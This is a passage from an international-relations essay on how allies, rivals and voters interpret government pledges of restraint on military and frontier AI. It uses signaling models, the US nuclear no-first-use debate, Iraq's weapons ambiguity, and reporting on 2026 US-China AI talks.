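In the middle row, if an unwilling protector promises support, its ally is equally likely to win the whole prize or fight alone. The promise is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the protector, which does better by admitting that it won't help. The rival can believe a promise of support when the chance that the rival is determined is between 37.5 percent and about 67 percent. If the chance is lower, an unwilling protector does better by bluffing, and if it is higher, even a willing protector won't risk the war.

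The promise can also become uninformative when the ally or the protector is strong. If the ally could win half its wars alone, an unwilling protector in the middle row would get 0.75 by bluffing, so it would promise too. If the protector were so powerful that the alliance would win at least 99 percent of the time, even a determined rival would give up the whole prize. Promising would then carry no risk, so any protector would do it and the rival would learn nothing. Trager concludes that a stronger protector can make war more likely because it can no longer signal its resolve. An overwhelming American lead in military AI could have this effect on American promises to allies.

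The mechanism also requires that the protector not want its ally to fight alone. Trager gives the counterexample of Belgium facing an invasion. Britain might want the Belgians to resist even without immediate British help, because an enemy that held Belgium could use it to attack Britain. Britain would then promise support even if it were unwilling to provide it.

A declaration of restraint could inform the rival for a related reason. In the middle row, a willing protector that disowned its ally would lose about 0.08, so the rival can believe a declaration from a protector that leaves its ally unsupported. Few AI pledges go as far as disowning an ally. If a government promises to require human approval for strikes but still promises to defend its allies, those allies have little reason to lower their demands, and the rival learns nothing through this mechanism.

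Conditional pledges are even harder to make credible. Trager finds that when wars end in outright victory or defeat, a protector can't credibly promise to help an ally only if it is attacked without provocation, because once a war begins, the protector has the same reasons to join no matter who started it. A promise to use autonomous weapons only to defend an ally that hadn't provoked the attack would have the same weakness, unless the protector cared about its reputation in later crises.

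Trager looks for this reasoning in the diplomacy of 1938 and 1939. A German memorandum of August 1938 argued that the Czechs would become reasonable only if Britain and France made clear that they wouldn't sacrifice soldiers for them. The next year, British planners warned that a pact might encourage "an intransigent attitude" in Poland and Romania and start a war before British forces were ready. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, asked the Poles to consult London before doing anything irrevocable. In mid-August 1939, Hitler argued that the Poles would be more "cocky" if Britain really meant to fight for Poland. He also noticed that Britain had declined to give Poland financial help.

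Hitler was wrong, and Britain declared war on September 3. The documents are good evidence that leaders infer a protector's intentions from its ally's behavior, but not that their inferences are accurate. Trager chose a case that met his conditions, and he acknowledges that no one has yet tested his central predictions directly with statistics.

RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* casts doubt on how often allies behave as the model assumes. It reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened to risk war. This may be because American promises rarely embolden allies, or because Washington holds them back in time. Concern for allies did, however, contribute to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya.

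In an extension of the model, the rival can learn what a protector has privately told its ally by watching the ally's behavior. Suppose Washington publicly pledges to keep humans in control of strikes but privately assures Tokyo that the pledge won't slow the defense of Japan. If Japan's position in a dispute over islands stays as firm as before, Beijing may guess that Tokyo received such an assurance.

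### Support that stays offstage

In *The logic of "Offstage" Signaling*, McManus and Yarhi-Milo ask why major powers often support allies quietly when the most visible support should deter enemies best. They look for the answer in the domestic politics of both the major power and its ally. For instance, an American president who publicly embraces an autocrat invites criticism at home.

McManus and Yarhi-Milo's *Appendix to “The Logic of ‘Offstage’ Signaling”* counts defense pacts and leaders' visits as "frontstage" support. It counts military aid and arms sales as "offstage" support, but only if the recipient is in the top 10 percent worldwide that year. Its data cover 1950 to 2008 in 7,187 observations, each for one country in one year. It measures democracy on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

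In one version of the analysis, a country 10 points higher on the scale had nearly double the odds of receiving frontstage support rather than none. Its odds of receiving only offstage support rather than none were more than 60 percent lower. Both patterns hold after the Cold War and when NATO members are excluded.

The offstage result depends on whether visits count as frontstage support. Without visits in that category, the link between autocracy and offstage support shrinks to about a quarter of its usual size and could be due to chance. Counting visits as frontstage is also debatable, because in the study's searches of the *New York Times*, a foreign leader's visit to the United States produced about seven fewer articles than a year of heavy military aid, although the searches covered only three months for visits.

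The findings suggest a problem for a president who wants to pledge restraint in public and reassure allies in private. Japan, South Korea and most NATO members are democracies, which usually get visible support, so their officials might take a purely private assurance as a downgrade. The more military disputes a country had with US rivals, the more often the United States gave it both frontstage and offstage support rather than frontstage support alone. Such an ally would probably want both a public restatement of the treaty and a briefing on what the AI pledge leaves out.

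### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent for an AI pledge that alarms allies is the American debate over nuclear declarations. A state that adopts no first use promises never to use nuclear weapons before an opponent does. A state can also make a similar sole-purpose declaration, that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to one. The United States has made neither pledge, which leaves adversaries to worry that a large conventional, chemical or biological attack on an ally might bring a nuclear response. An ally that borders a country with a much larger army may depend on that worry to deter an attack.

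In the summer of 2016, President Barack Obama's administration considered pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. Josh Rogin of the *Washington Post* reported in August that Japan, South Korea, Britain and France had privately expressed concern. He also reported that Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had told Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, that such a pledge would weaken deterrence of North Korea. Secretary of State John Kerry and Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter also opposed the change. Obama dropped the idea and kept his 2010 policy that the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack.

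Joe Biden favored a sole-purpose declaration as vice president, and during his 2020 campaign he promised to work toward one in consultation with allies. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were lobbying him not to change the policy. They feared a new declaration would weaken deterrence of Russia and China.

Biden's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, still described deterring nuclear attack as the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons. It added that the United States would consider using them only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The administration rejected both no-first-use and sole-purpose declarations as too risky, partly because some allies were especially vulnerable to devastating non-nuclear attacks. It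 kept a sole-purpose declaration as a goal and promised to work toward it with allies.

This appears to be subversion, because a pledge that might have reassured Russia or China would have done too much harm to relations with Japan and Germany. China has the opposite problem. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its only formal treaty ally is North Korea, so it had little to lose with allies by making the promise, and many American officials doubt that it would keep it.

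Some supporters of no first use think that American officials exaggerated the allies' opposition or used it as an excuse. Abe denied having discussed the subject with Harris. Katsuya Okada, Japan's foreign minister in 2009 and 2010, was sympathetic to no first use. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has argued that a small group of Japanese security officials drove Tokyo's objections. In August 2021, former US Defense Secretary William Perry and other Americans wrote to Japanese party leaders, asking them not to oppose a no-first-use declaration and to make clear that Japan would not respond to one by building nuclear weapons.

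American opponents of declaring restraint had their own reasons. A defense secretary who wants to keep every military option can tell the president that Japan will panic. Because allies mostly object in private, the public often hears about their objections from officials with a stake in the decision.

Still, five governments in Europe, Asia and Australia reportedly objected in 2021, which is hard to attribute to a few officials in Tokyo. The opposition was probably real, but it may not have been decisive, since much of the Pentagon would have resisted the change anyway. Because neither president made the declaration, nobody knows whether any ally would have armed itself or turned to a rival.

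### From nuclear weapons to AI

A promise of human control over military AI should alarm allies less than a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The nuclear pledge would stop the United States from using those weapons to defend an ally that was losing a conventional war. With human control, it could still use any weapon once an officer approved. The delay for approval would matter most against incoming missiles or drone swarms, and a pledge about "major" decisions might not cover those defenses. Many allies also endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, so modest limits don't seem to worry them.

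Frontier AI differs from military protection because allies use it themselves. An ally's hospitals, banks and armed forces may run on American models and American chips, in data centers that American companies own. How a pledge to restrain frontier AI affects the ally therefore depends heavily on the pledge's form. An ally that feared falling behind might welcome a cap on training, which would slow both it and its protector. If the United States instead suspended foreigners' access to a powerful model on safety grounds, the ally would lose the capability while the United States kept it, and a rival would see little restraint in that.

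Allies can also find alternative AI models more easily than a new nuclear protector. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, an opinion piece from September 2026, warns that if Washington forces countries to pick sides, more of them may switch to China's cheaper and more open models. An ally can adopt such a model much faster than it can build a bomb, so its threat to hedge is more credible. The hedge is also easier to reverse, so Washington may worry about it less.

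The state also depends on its allies. American AI companies need advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the US government wanted to enforce a limit on frontier AI training by controlling chips, it would need help from the Taiwanese and Dutch governments.

### Data centers abroad

President Trump's White House news conference on November 20, 2026, after his trip to Asia, showed how one statement can reach all these audiences. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he said he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. He also announced that his administration would not let American companies build data centers in other countries.

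Trump softened this almost at once, saying that companies could build abroad but would face "a tremendous tax", according to The Post Millennial's *Trump will NOT allow US companies to build overseas data centers*. He mentioned a planned data center in Finland and declared that "we're not allowing that to happen". TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that the project is part of a $15 billion investment by Google, and that Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada. Finland and Canada are both NATO members. Trump had already said in September that he was "not happy" with Google's Finnish plans, as ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) reported.

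The ban isn't settled policy. Trump said he hadn't yet discussed it with his team, and he gave no tax rate, timetable or enforcement details, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Only Congress can impose taxes, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* noted that the opposition had just won control of both chambers.

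Trump justified penalizing US companies that build data centers abroad by saying that otherwise "China will take all of them". Chinese companies do get around American chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries for that reason, according to The Standard's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) describes the rule as a license requirement for chips going to data centers anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Unlike this rule, which targets Chinese customers, a general ban on building abroad would also affect Finnish ones.

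American hawks could take the remark as proof that talks with Xi hadn't softened Trump. Voters near proposed sites heard that more data centers might be coming, although local voters had favored limits in 53 of 54 recent ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by IBTimes UK. The Finnish government heard that an American president might withhold infrastructure from a treaty ally. Trump may not carry out the threat, but a Finnish official who saw even a one in five chance that he would do so would have a reason to look for European suppliers. The remark also gave Beijing no evidence of restraint, since Trump wanted to move the computing power to the United States, not reduce it.

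### What allies have said about the US-China talks

Allied governments appear to have said little in public about the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. After the September summit, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Most of the published reaction has come from commentators. The economist García Herrero (2026) complained in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither power meant to slow down and that Europe was not part of the conversation.

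The best evidence of official attitudes concerns the May summit in Beijing and isn't specific to AI. In War on the Rocks' *Asian Reactions to Trump's Summit with Xi*, William Chou of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described "cautious relief" among Japanese officials, partly because there was no concrete framework for US-Chinese cooperation. A Japanese economic official worried that new trade and investment boards would let China normalize the idea of a "G2", in which the two powers settle matters between themselves. If Japanese officials feel the same way about AI, they may object less to the limits in a US-China agreement than to being left out of the negotiations.

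Allied leaders may also keep quiet because of their own voters. *US allies' foreign policy alignment in an era of great power competition* (Lee, Yang and Son, 2025) reports a 2021 survey experiment that asked South Koreans about a leader who publicly agreed to join the Quad, a security group of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. When the leader backed out under Chinese threats, respondents' approval fell. Those who favored the United States punished the reversal strongly, while those who favored China accepted or even rewarded it. Lee and colleagues argue that this penalty makes allied leaders slow to commit but more credible once they do. A South Korean president who endorsed an American AI pledge could face a similar penalty if the next US administration dropped the pledge and expected South Korea to follow.

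## Rivals who hear what was meant for others

A government that pledges restraint on AI often also promises its voters that it will win the AI race. A rival hears both statements and could dismiss the talk of winning as a performance for voters, or the pledge as a performance for nervous allies.

### Weighing a pledge against talk of winning

Identifying a statement's intended audience doesn't show whether the statement is true. A president who promises voters victory may mean it, and one message can serve several purposes. Chubb and Wang (2023) examined China's 2016 propaganda campaign about the Philippines' legal case over the South China Sea. They considered four explanations (that Beijing wanted to mobilize its citizens, signal to foreigners, divert attention or pacify the public) and argued that all four were compatible. If so, a foreign ministry would have been wrong to look for a single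 intended audience.

The rival does better to compare how often restrained and unrestrained governments would make the same pledge. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival starts with the 40 percent prior used earlier and that a restrained government always makes the pledge. If only the rival is listening, an unrestrained government makes it just 20 percent of the time, perhaps because it fears exposure. If voters and allies also reward the pledge, an unrestrained government makes it 80 percent of the time, because it benefits even if the rival doesn't believe it.

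The rival then hears the government talk about winning. Suppose that 90 percent of unrestrained governments talk this way, and that 60 percent of restrained ones also do because their voters like it.

| How often unrestrained governments pledge | Rival's belief in restraint after the pledge | Belief after the talk of winning as well |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 69% |
| 50% | 57% | 47% |
| 80% | 45% | 36% |

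The pledge loses most of its value as evidence of restraint once the rival thinks an unrestrained government would make it to please someone else. In the bottom row, the two statements together leave the rival trusting the government less than it did at the start.

The last column depends heavily on how well the rival understands the speaker's politics. If it thinks that all American politicians talk about winning, whatever they intend, the belief in the top row stays at 77 percent. If it thinks that only 10 percent of restrained governments would talk this way, the belief falls to 27 percent. The calculation also treats the two statements as independent evidence, which they may not be. A president who has just promised restraint can be accused of weakness, so he may need the tough talk more than one who has promised nothing.

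Real governments may learn less from new statements than this arithmetic suggests. Foreign policy decisions usually involve groups of advisers, and in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues found that groups start with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals do and revise it less when new information arrives.

### Reassurance, alarm and emboldening

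A rival's reaction depends on what it wants as well as what it believes. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to show a greedy state strength and resolve. Doing the same with an insecure state can set off a security dilemma, in which each side arms for defense and the other mistakes this for preparation to attack. Jervis had drawn a similar contrast between a spiral model and a deterrence model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, according to a summary from MIT.

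A pledge reassures a rival that has been arming mainly out of fear if it makes the rival confident enough in the speaker's restraint that arming seems wasteful. The pledge must also cover what the rival fears. A promise to keep AI models away from terrorists does little to reassure a general worried about drone swarms.

A pledge of restraint is likely to alarm a rival that thinks governments with something to hide are the keenest to make one. Suppose that half of restrained governments make the pledge, because the rest see no need or fear their own hawks, while 90 percent of unrestrained ones make it to cover a build-up. If the rival initially saw a 40 percent chance that the speaker was restrained, the pledge lowers that to 27 percent. A rival is more likely to reason this way if the pledge would slow its own programs more than the speaker's, or if it comes alongside an expansion such as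 the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The rival's own strength may also make alarm more likely. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, reports experimental evidence from the United States and China that a sense of national power makes people see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs.

A pledge of restraint emboldens a rival only if the rival is greedy and believes the pledge. Such a rival, considering whether to seize a disputed island, might gain 6 if the speaker holds back and lose 8 if the speaker responds in full. It will attack once it thinks the chance of restraint is above 57 percent. A pledge that raises its estimate from 40 to 77 percent therefore invites the attack, although the same change would have calmed an insecure rival. The pledge must also affect the island's defense. A promise to require human approval barely helps the attacker if officers can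 approve a response in two minutes and the landing takes six hours.

A declaration of restraint can also embolden a rival that doesn't trust the speaker's goodwill. The rival may decide that the speaker wants limits because it is falling behind or can't afford to compete, and that more pressure will therefore win more concessions. The speaker can try to prevent this by demonstrating how fast its officers can act, but that may frighten an insecure rival. Each state therefore has to guess what kind of rival it faces.

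### What experiments in China and the United States found

Many scholars and officials have hoped that governments would misread each other less if they considered the other side's perspective. JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that this idea has influenced the foreign policy of recent US Democratic administrations. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek tested it in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024) with parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics.

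*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a study from 2016 in which American and Chinese respondents read about a confrontation between their countries in the South China Sea or near Hawaii. Both groups attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones, and Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones. The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before answering. This made Americans more willing to answer a de-escalating step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate, because they took the step as a sign of weakness.

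That survey result is evidence of emboldening, and it suggests that an American pledge could invite pressure from a public that has thought carefully about American motives. But the finding is a decade old, and American views of China have changed since. Abbe reports that the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. Favorable views rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2026, though 71 percent still saw China unfavorably. She thinks Americans today might respond more as the Chinese did in 2016. The direction of the effect is also unsettled. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of American and Chinese survey data that has not been peer-reviewed, finds that taking the other side's perspective reduces support for escalation and that nationalism is a more consistent source of hawkish views.

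Distrust seems hard to reduce by other means. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that theorists expect to calm such fears: whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these prompts appeared to reduce the sense of threat easily. A government that pledged to use AI only for defense would be relying on the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons.

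A rival also has to judge what the other leader's public will hold him to. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes, one hypothetical and one that reminded respondents of selected recent events. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had first made an explicit threat to use force, which fits Weeks's argument that autocrats can face audience costs. But they approved of bluster, or vague threats that come to nothing. A foreign listener therefore has more reason to take an explicit Chinese threat seriously than a vague one, since Beijing can bluster without losing approval at home.

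Weiss and Dafoe also found that Chinese citizens approved more of restraint when the government linked it to future success or recalled the country's history of injustice at foreign hands. Beijing could make a pledge on military AI popular by telling its citizens that patience now will bring strength later. But an American analyst would read that explanation as describing a build-up, so the argument that makes restraint acceptable at home is close to the one that would most alarm the rival.

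Weiss and Dafoe studied threats rather than promises of restraint. Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), one of several experiments described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, comes closer by examining leaders who enter a conflict after promising not to fight. Audiences punish these leaders for their inconsistency and also withdraw the credit they had earned for being peaceful. Some promises of restraint may therefore bind a leader more than the earlier discussion of hawkish voters suggests, though the public will notice a war sooner than a change in targeting software.

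The experiments by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek and by Weiss and Dafoe asked about territorial disputes, not AI. A withdrawing ship is visible, but restraint on AI often means that something didn't happen inside a data center or a command system, so a suspicious person has more room to assume the worst. The studies also surveyed citizens, while officials and officers would be the first to interpret a real pledge. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Kertzer found in a 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide.

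### Iraq before 2003

Iraq shows how badly a rival can misread a state that has largely given up its weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to surrender its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had been hiding, without keeping records good enough to prove it later. Saddam Hussein needed to convince Washington that the weapons were gone, but any proof would also reach Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s.

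*Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011), by Charles Duelfer and Stephen Dyson, argues that the American and Iraqi governments each filled gaps in their knowledge with their own assumptions. Duelfer had led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported no significant stockpiles, and had unusual access to decision-makers on both sides. In their account, Saddam worried about Iran and had reason to leave some doubt about his arsenal. He also thought American intelligence was good enough to know the truth, so he took the accusations that he was hiding weapons as a pretext. American officials assumed he was evasive because he was hiding weapons from them, and gave little weight to his concern about Iran. In custody in 2004, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had been more concerned about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United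 States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström formally modeled this kind of behavior in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a small power may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections, and a big power must decide what to do without knowing. Ambiguity substitutes for weapons because a state that might be armed gets some of the protection of one that is, so it has less reason to acquire weapons. The big power dislikes the uncertainty, but ending it could lead more small powers to arm.

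Their model has one audience, but Iraq had at least two, Iran and the United States. In an example with invented numbers, Iran stays away if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that Iraq has chemical weapons, and the United States invades if it sees more than a 50 percent chance. Iraq is safe from both as long as their estimates lie between 20 and 50 percent. If the attacks of September 11, 2001 lower the American threshold to 10 percent, no estimate shared by both countries keeps Iraq safe. Iraq's policy of keeping others in doubt would then fail after working for years, even though Iraq had not changed what it said or did.

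In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes that Iraq deliberately created doubt as a deterrent. She argues that the regime's problem was its past cheating. Every admission exposed an earlier lie, gave inspectors grounds to look for more, and brought no certain reward. Saddam's officials also struggled to make subordinates cooperate, because people who had spent years hiding documents were afraid to produce them.

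Attempts to comply could even look like concealment. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about an intercepted Iraqi order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured records for *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), concluded that the Iraqis had been trying to remove traces of old programs to avoid suspicion.

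Saddam's remark about Iran supports the ambiguity account, but a defeated leader has reason to present his failures as strategy. Records from the time are probably better evidence of the regime's aims, though a dictator might not write down a decision to keep Iran uncertain. Saddam may have feared Iran and also been unable to organize a convincing confession.

The two accounts imply different dangers for AI pledges. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, a government that admits to having broken an earlier pledge could lose the most trust just as it begins to comply. If the ambiguity account is right, a state whose autonomous weapons are worse than its rivals believe may refuse inspections that would prove its restraint, because those inspections would also reveal its weakness.

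### How Beijing reads American talk of a race

Scott Bessent, who helped lead the AI talks with China, told the Economic Club of New York on June 23, 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he ranked this above safety and job losses. He added that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". In September, weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, he said at an event hosted by the conservative outlet Breitbart that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

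The obvious audiences for the remarks were financiers and conservative readers. What Beijing should infer from them depends on which pledge it is judging. In May, Bessent had described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, which a government could sincerely want while also wanting to win. The remarks would count heavily against a pledge to limit the government's own frontier training, because such a limit is hard to reconcile with wanting to win.

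The closest Chinese expert reading of this argument is Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Three research assistants at a Fudan center on AI governance wrote it in May, before the June and September speeches but after Bessent claimed that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead". They read this claim both as an attempt to show that raising the subject was not a sign of weakness and as an admission that the United States now had to treat China as a peer. They noticed that Bessent called China both "substantially behind us" and very advanced, and thought this left him room to maneuver. They saw his plan to put American values into AI models and spread them around the world as an ambition to write the rules for everyone.

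They then checked whether the lead was real. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, they noted that in March 2026 the best American model outscored the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on the Arena benchmark, although private AI investment was about 23 times higher in the United States. To judge sincerity, they discounted what Jervis calls signals and looked at an index, chip exports, which they called the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides.

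This reading is calmer than an alarmed or emboldened one. It may not be typical, since research assistants don't make policy, and a Chinese military planner may take talk of winning more literally. The essay also appeared in English, so it may have been intended to show Americans a reasonable China.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May that China and the United States, "as two leading AI powers", needed to work together on developing and governing AI. This official response contradicted Bessent's explanation of the talks by presenting the two countries as equals, but it avoided discussing who was ahead.

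Bessent's explanation could make Chinese restraint harder for Xi to justify. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested several ways a leader might justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Most raised his approval above the baseline, including an appeal to China's peaceful identity. Approval fell below the baseline only when he backed down under American military threats. John Koo and Quek found that during the US-China trade war, the Chinese government could reduce the political damage of de-escalating by presenting it as a win. A similar American claim could undermine that effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. Both findings come from the University of Hong Kong summary, and neither concerns AI. But they suggest that an American official who credits American strength for China's cooperation makes that cooperation harder for Beijing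 to defend at home.

The June remark also shows emboldening in Washington. Bessent attributed China's willingness to talk to weakness and concluded that the United States should press on. If Chinese officials reason the same way about American pledges, each government will treat the other's restraint as proof that its own build-up is working.

### How Americans read China's calls for human control

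American analysts have doubted Chinese statements about human control since well before the 2026 summits. In April 2018, China's delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. China defined such weapons narrowly, as systems that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. The ban would therefore have allowed most of the weapons militaries were likely to build, and a government could have proposed it whether or not it intended restraint. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that on the day China called for the ban, its air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

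In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Researchers at Fudan University call this a milestone and say many observers took it as a sign that AI talks could extend to wider strategic matters. American skeptics judge Chinese promises more harshly. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, written after the May summit, Harding (2026) found it ironic that China appealed for both sides to "honor our words", because he accused its government of industrial espionage and of benefiting from smuggled American chips. He wasn't writing about human control, but a reader who shares his view would give a Chinese pledge on that subject little weight. Others see Chinese proposals as an attempt to slow the leader down. A ChinaTechNews headline from September described Beijing's proposal for UN controls on AI as a bid "to smash Western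 tech monopolies".

These readings leave out a motive that would make the Chinese calls more believable. The Communist Party insists on its own command of the armed forces, and weapons that choose targets without orders weaken that command. The party therefore has a reason to want human control apart from pleasing Americans. This motive supports a pledge to keep commanders in charge of major decisions, but not a promise to build fewer drones or let foreigners inspect them.

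Habits of interpretation may partly explain this neglect. According to Abbe, psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain other people's behavior by fixed traits and single motives, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. In one study she describes, American adults wanted both sides to reduce military activity in the South China Sea but generally assumed that Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate. Such averages are a poor guide to how any particular analyst thinks, and Abbe warns that they can become stereotypes themselves.

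American experts are also speaking to colleagues and future employers when they interpret China. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found diverse opinions about China, but many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed described instances of professional pressure. Published American readings of China's pledges are therefore probably somewhat more suspicious than private ones. Chinese analysts who rely on published readings may overestimate how settled opinion in Washington is.

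## Speaking differently to each audience: vague wording, separate readouts and choice of channel

A government that knows its rivals are listening can try to give each audience a different message. It can choose words that each audience will interpret differently, publish its own account of a meeting while the other side publishes another, or leave a delicate point for a minister to make in a television interview. All three appeared in American and Chinese statements on AI between September and November 2026, whether or not anyone planned it. A government can also reassure one audience privately, though democratic allies may take this as a downgrade.

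### Words that each listener can read its own way

In a CNBC interview on November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent described their understanding in three ways, all quoted by Frudd. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

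These promises differ in scope. A rule about "any" decision would cover software that plans a supply truck's route, while a rule about "major" actions would exempt that software and perhaps a small drone strike. A rule about launching an operation might let software pick every target once a person had started the operation. "Involved" is just as loose, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who watches a screen and can step in.

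News agencies emphasized different parts of Bessent's account. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, led with the broad promise that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI. A Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, led with the narrower ban on autonomous major actions. Both reports were accurate, but their readers could have formed different expectations.

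Vague wording lets a government please listeners who would disagree about anything more exact. Suppose Washington pledges that "major" military actions will wait for an officer's approval, and that actions run from 0 to 100 in size. Beijing takes "major" to mean anything above 20, and Tokyo takes it to mean anything above 80. Washington doesn't have to correct either reading, so Beijing can believe that most American strikes will wait for an officer while Tokyo believes that its missile defenses are unaffected.

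If an American system acts without a person involved, and every size of action is equally likely, there is a 60 percent chance that Beijing will call it a breach and Tokyo won't. That would expose the misunderstanding, and Washington would have to explain in the middle of a crisis what it had meant. Until then, nobody outside the government knows where the line is, and the officers and software suppliers who must observe it may not know either.

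But leaders may also speak vaguely because they haven't agreed on anything more precise, as Trump's account of his talks with Xi suggests. Trump told NBC on November 19 that they both thought at least some minimal limits on SI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, HK01, Hong Kong).

### A conversation that can survive a leak

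Officials can also keep an observer in the dark when the observer hears every word and understands it. Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2020), in *Subversive Conversations*, study two people who want the same decision but each hold part of the information needed to make it. A third party with different interests can read everything they write to each other, because hackers steal emails and courts subpoena memos. Antic and colleagues call a conversation subversive if the two still reach the decision they would have reached in complete privacy. (In the cheap-talk model, by contrast, subversion meant that a second listener destroyed a believable statement.)

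Their example involves two managers and a mine, but the same numbers fit an AI pledge. A Treasury official knows the diplomatic benefit of promising human control of strikes, and a Pentagon official knows the military cost. The benefit and the cost are each equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1. Both officials want the pledge if the benefit at least equals the cost. Congress wants it only if the benefit is greater than the cost, and will object unless it sees at least an even chance of that.

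Of the nine combinations, the benefit exceeds the cost in three, equals it in three and is smaller in three. If the officials emailed each other their figures, Congress could obtain the emails and block the pledge whenever the benefit equaled the cost. The pledge would then go ahead in three cases instead of the six the officials want, though they can do better by talking in stages.

1. The Treasury official speaks first. If the benefit is 1/2, she says so. If it is 0 or 1, she says only that she isn't sure yet.
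2. If she said 1/2, the Pentagon official recommends the pledge at a cost of 0 or 1/2 and rejects it at a cost of 1. If she wasn't sure, he recommends it at a cost of 0. At any higher cost, he hands the question back without giving a figure.
3. If the question comes back, she recommends the pledge if the benefit is 1 and rejects it if the benefit is 0.

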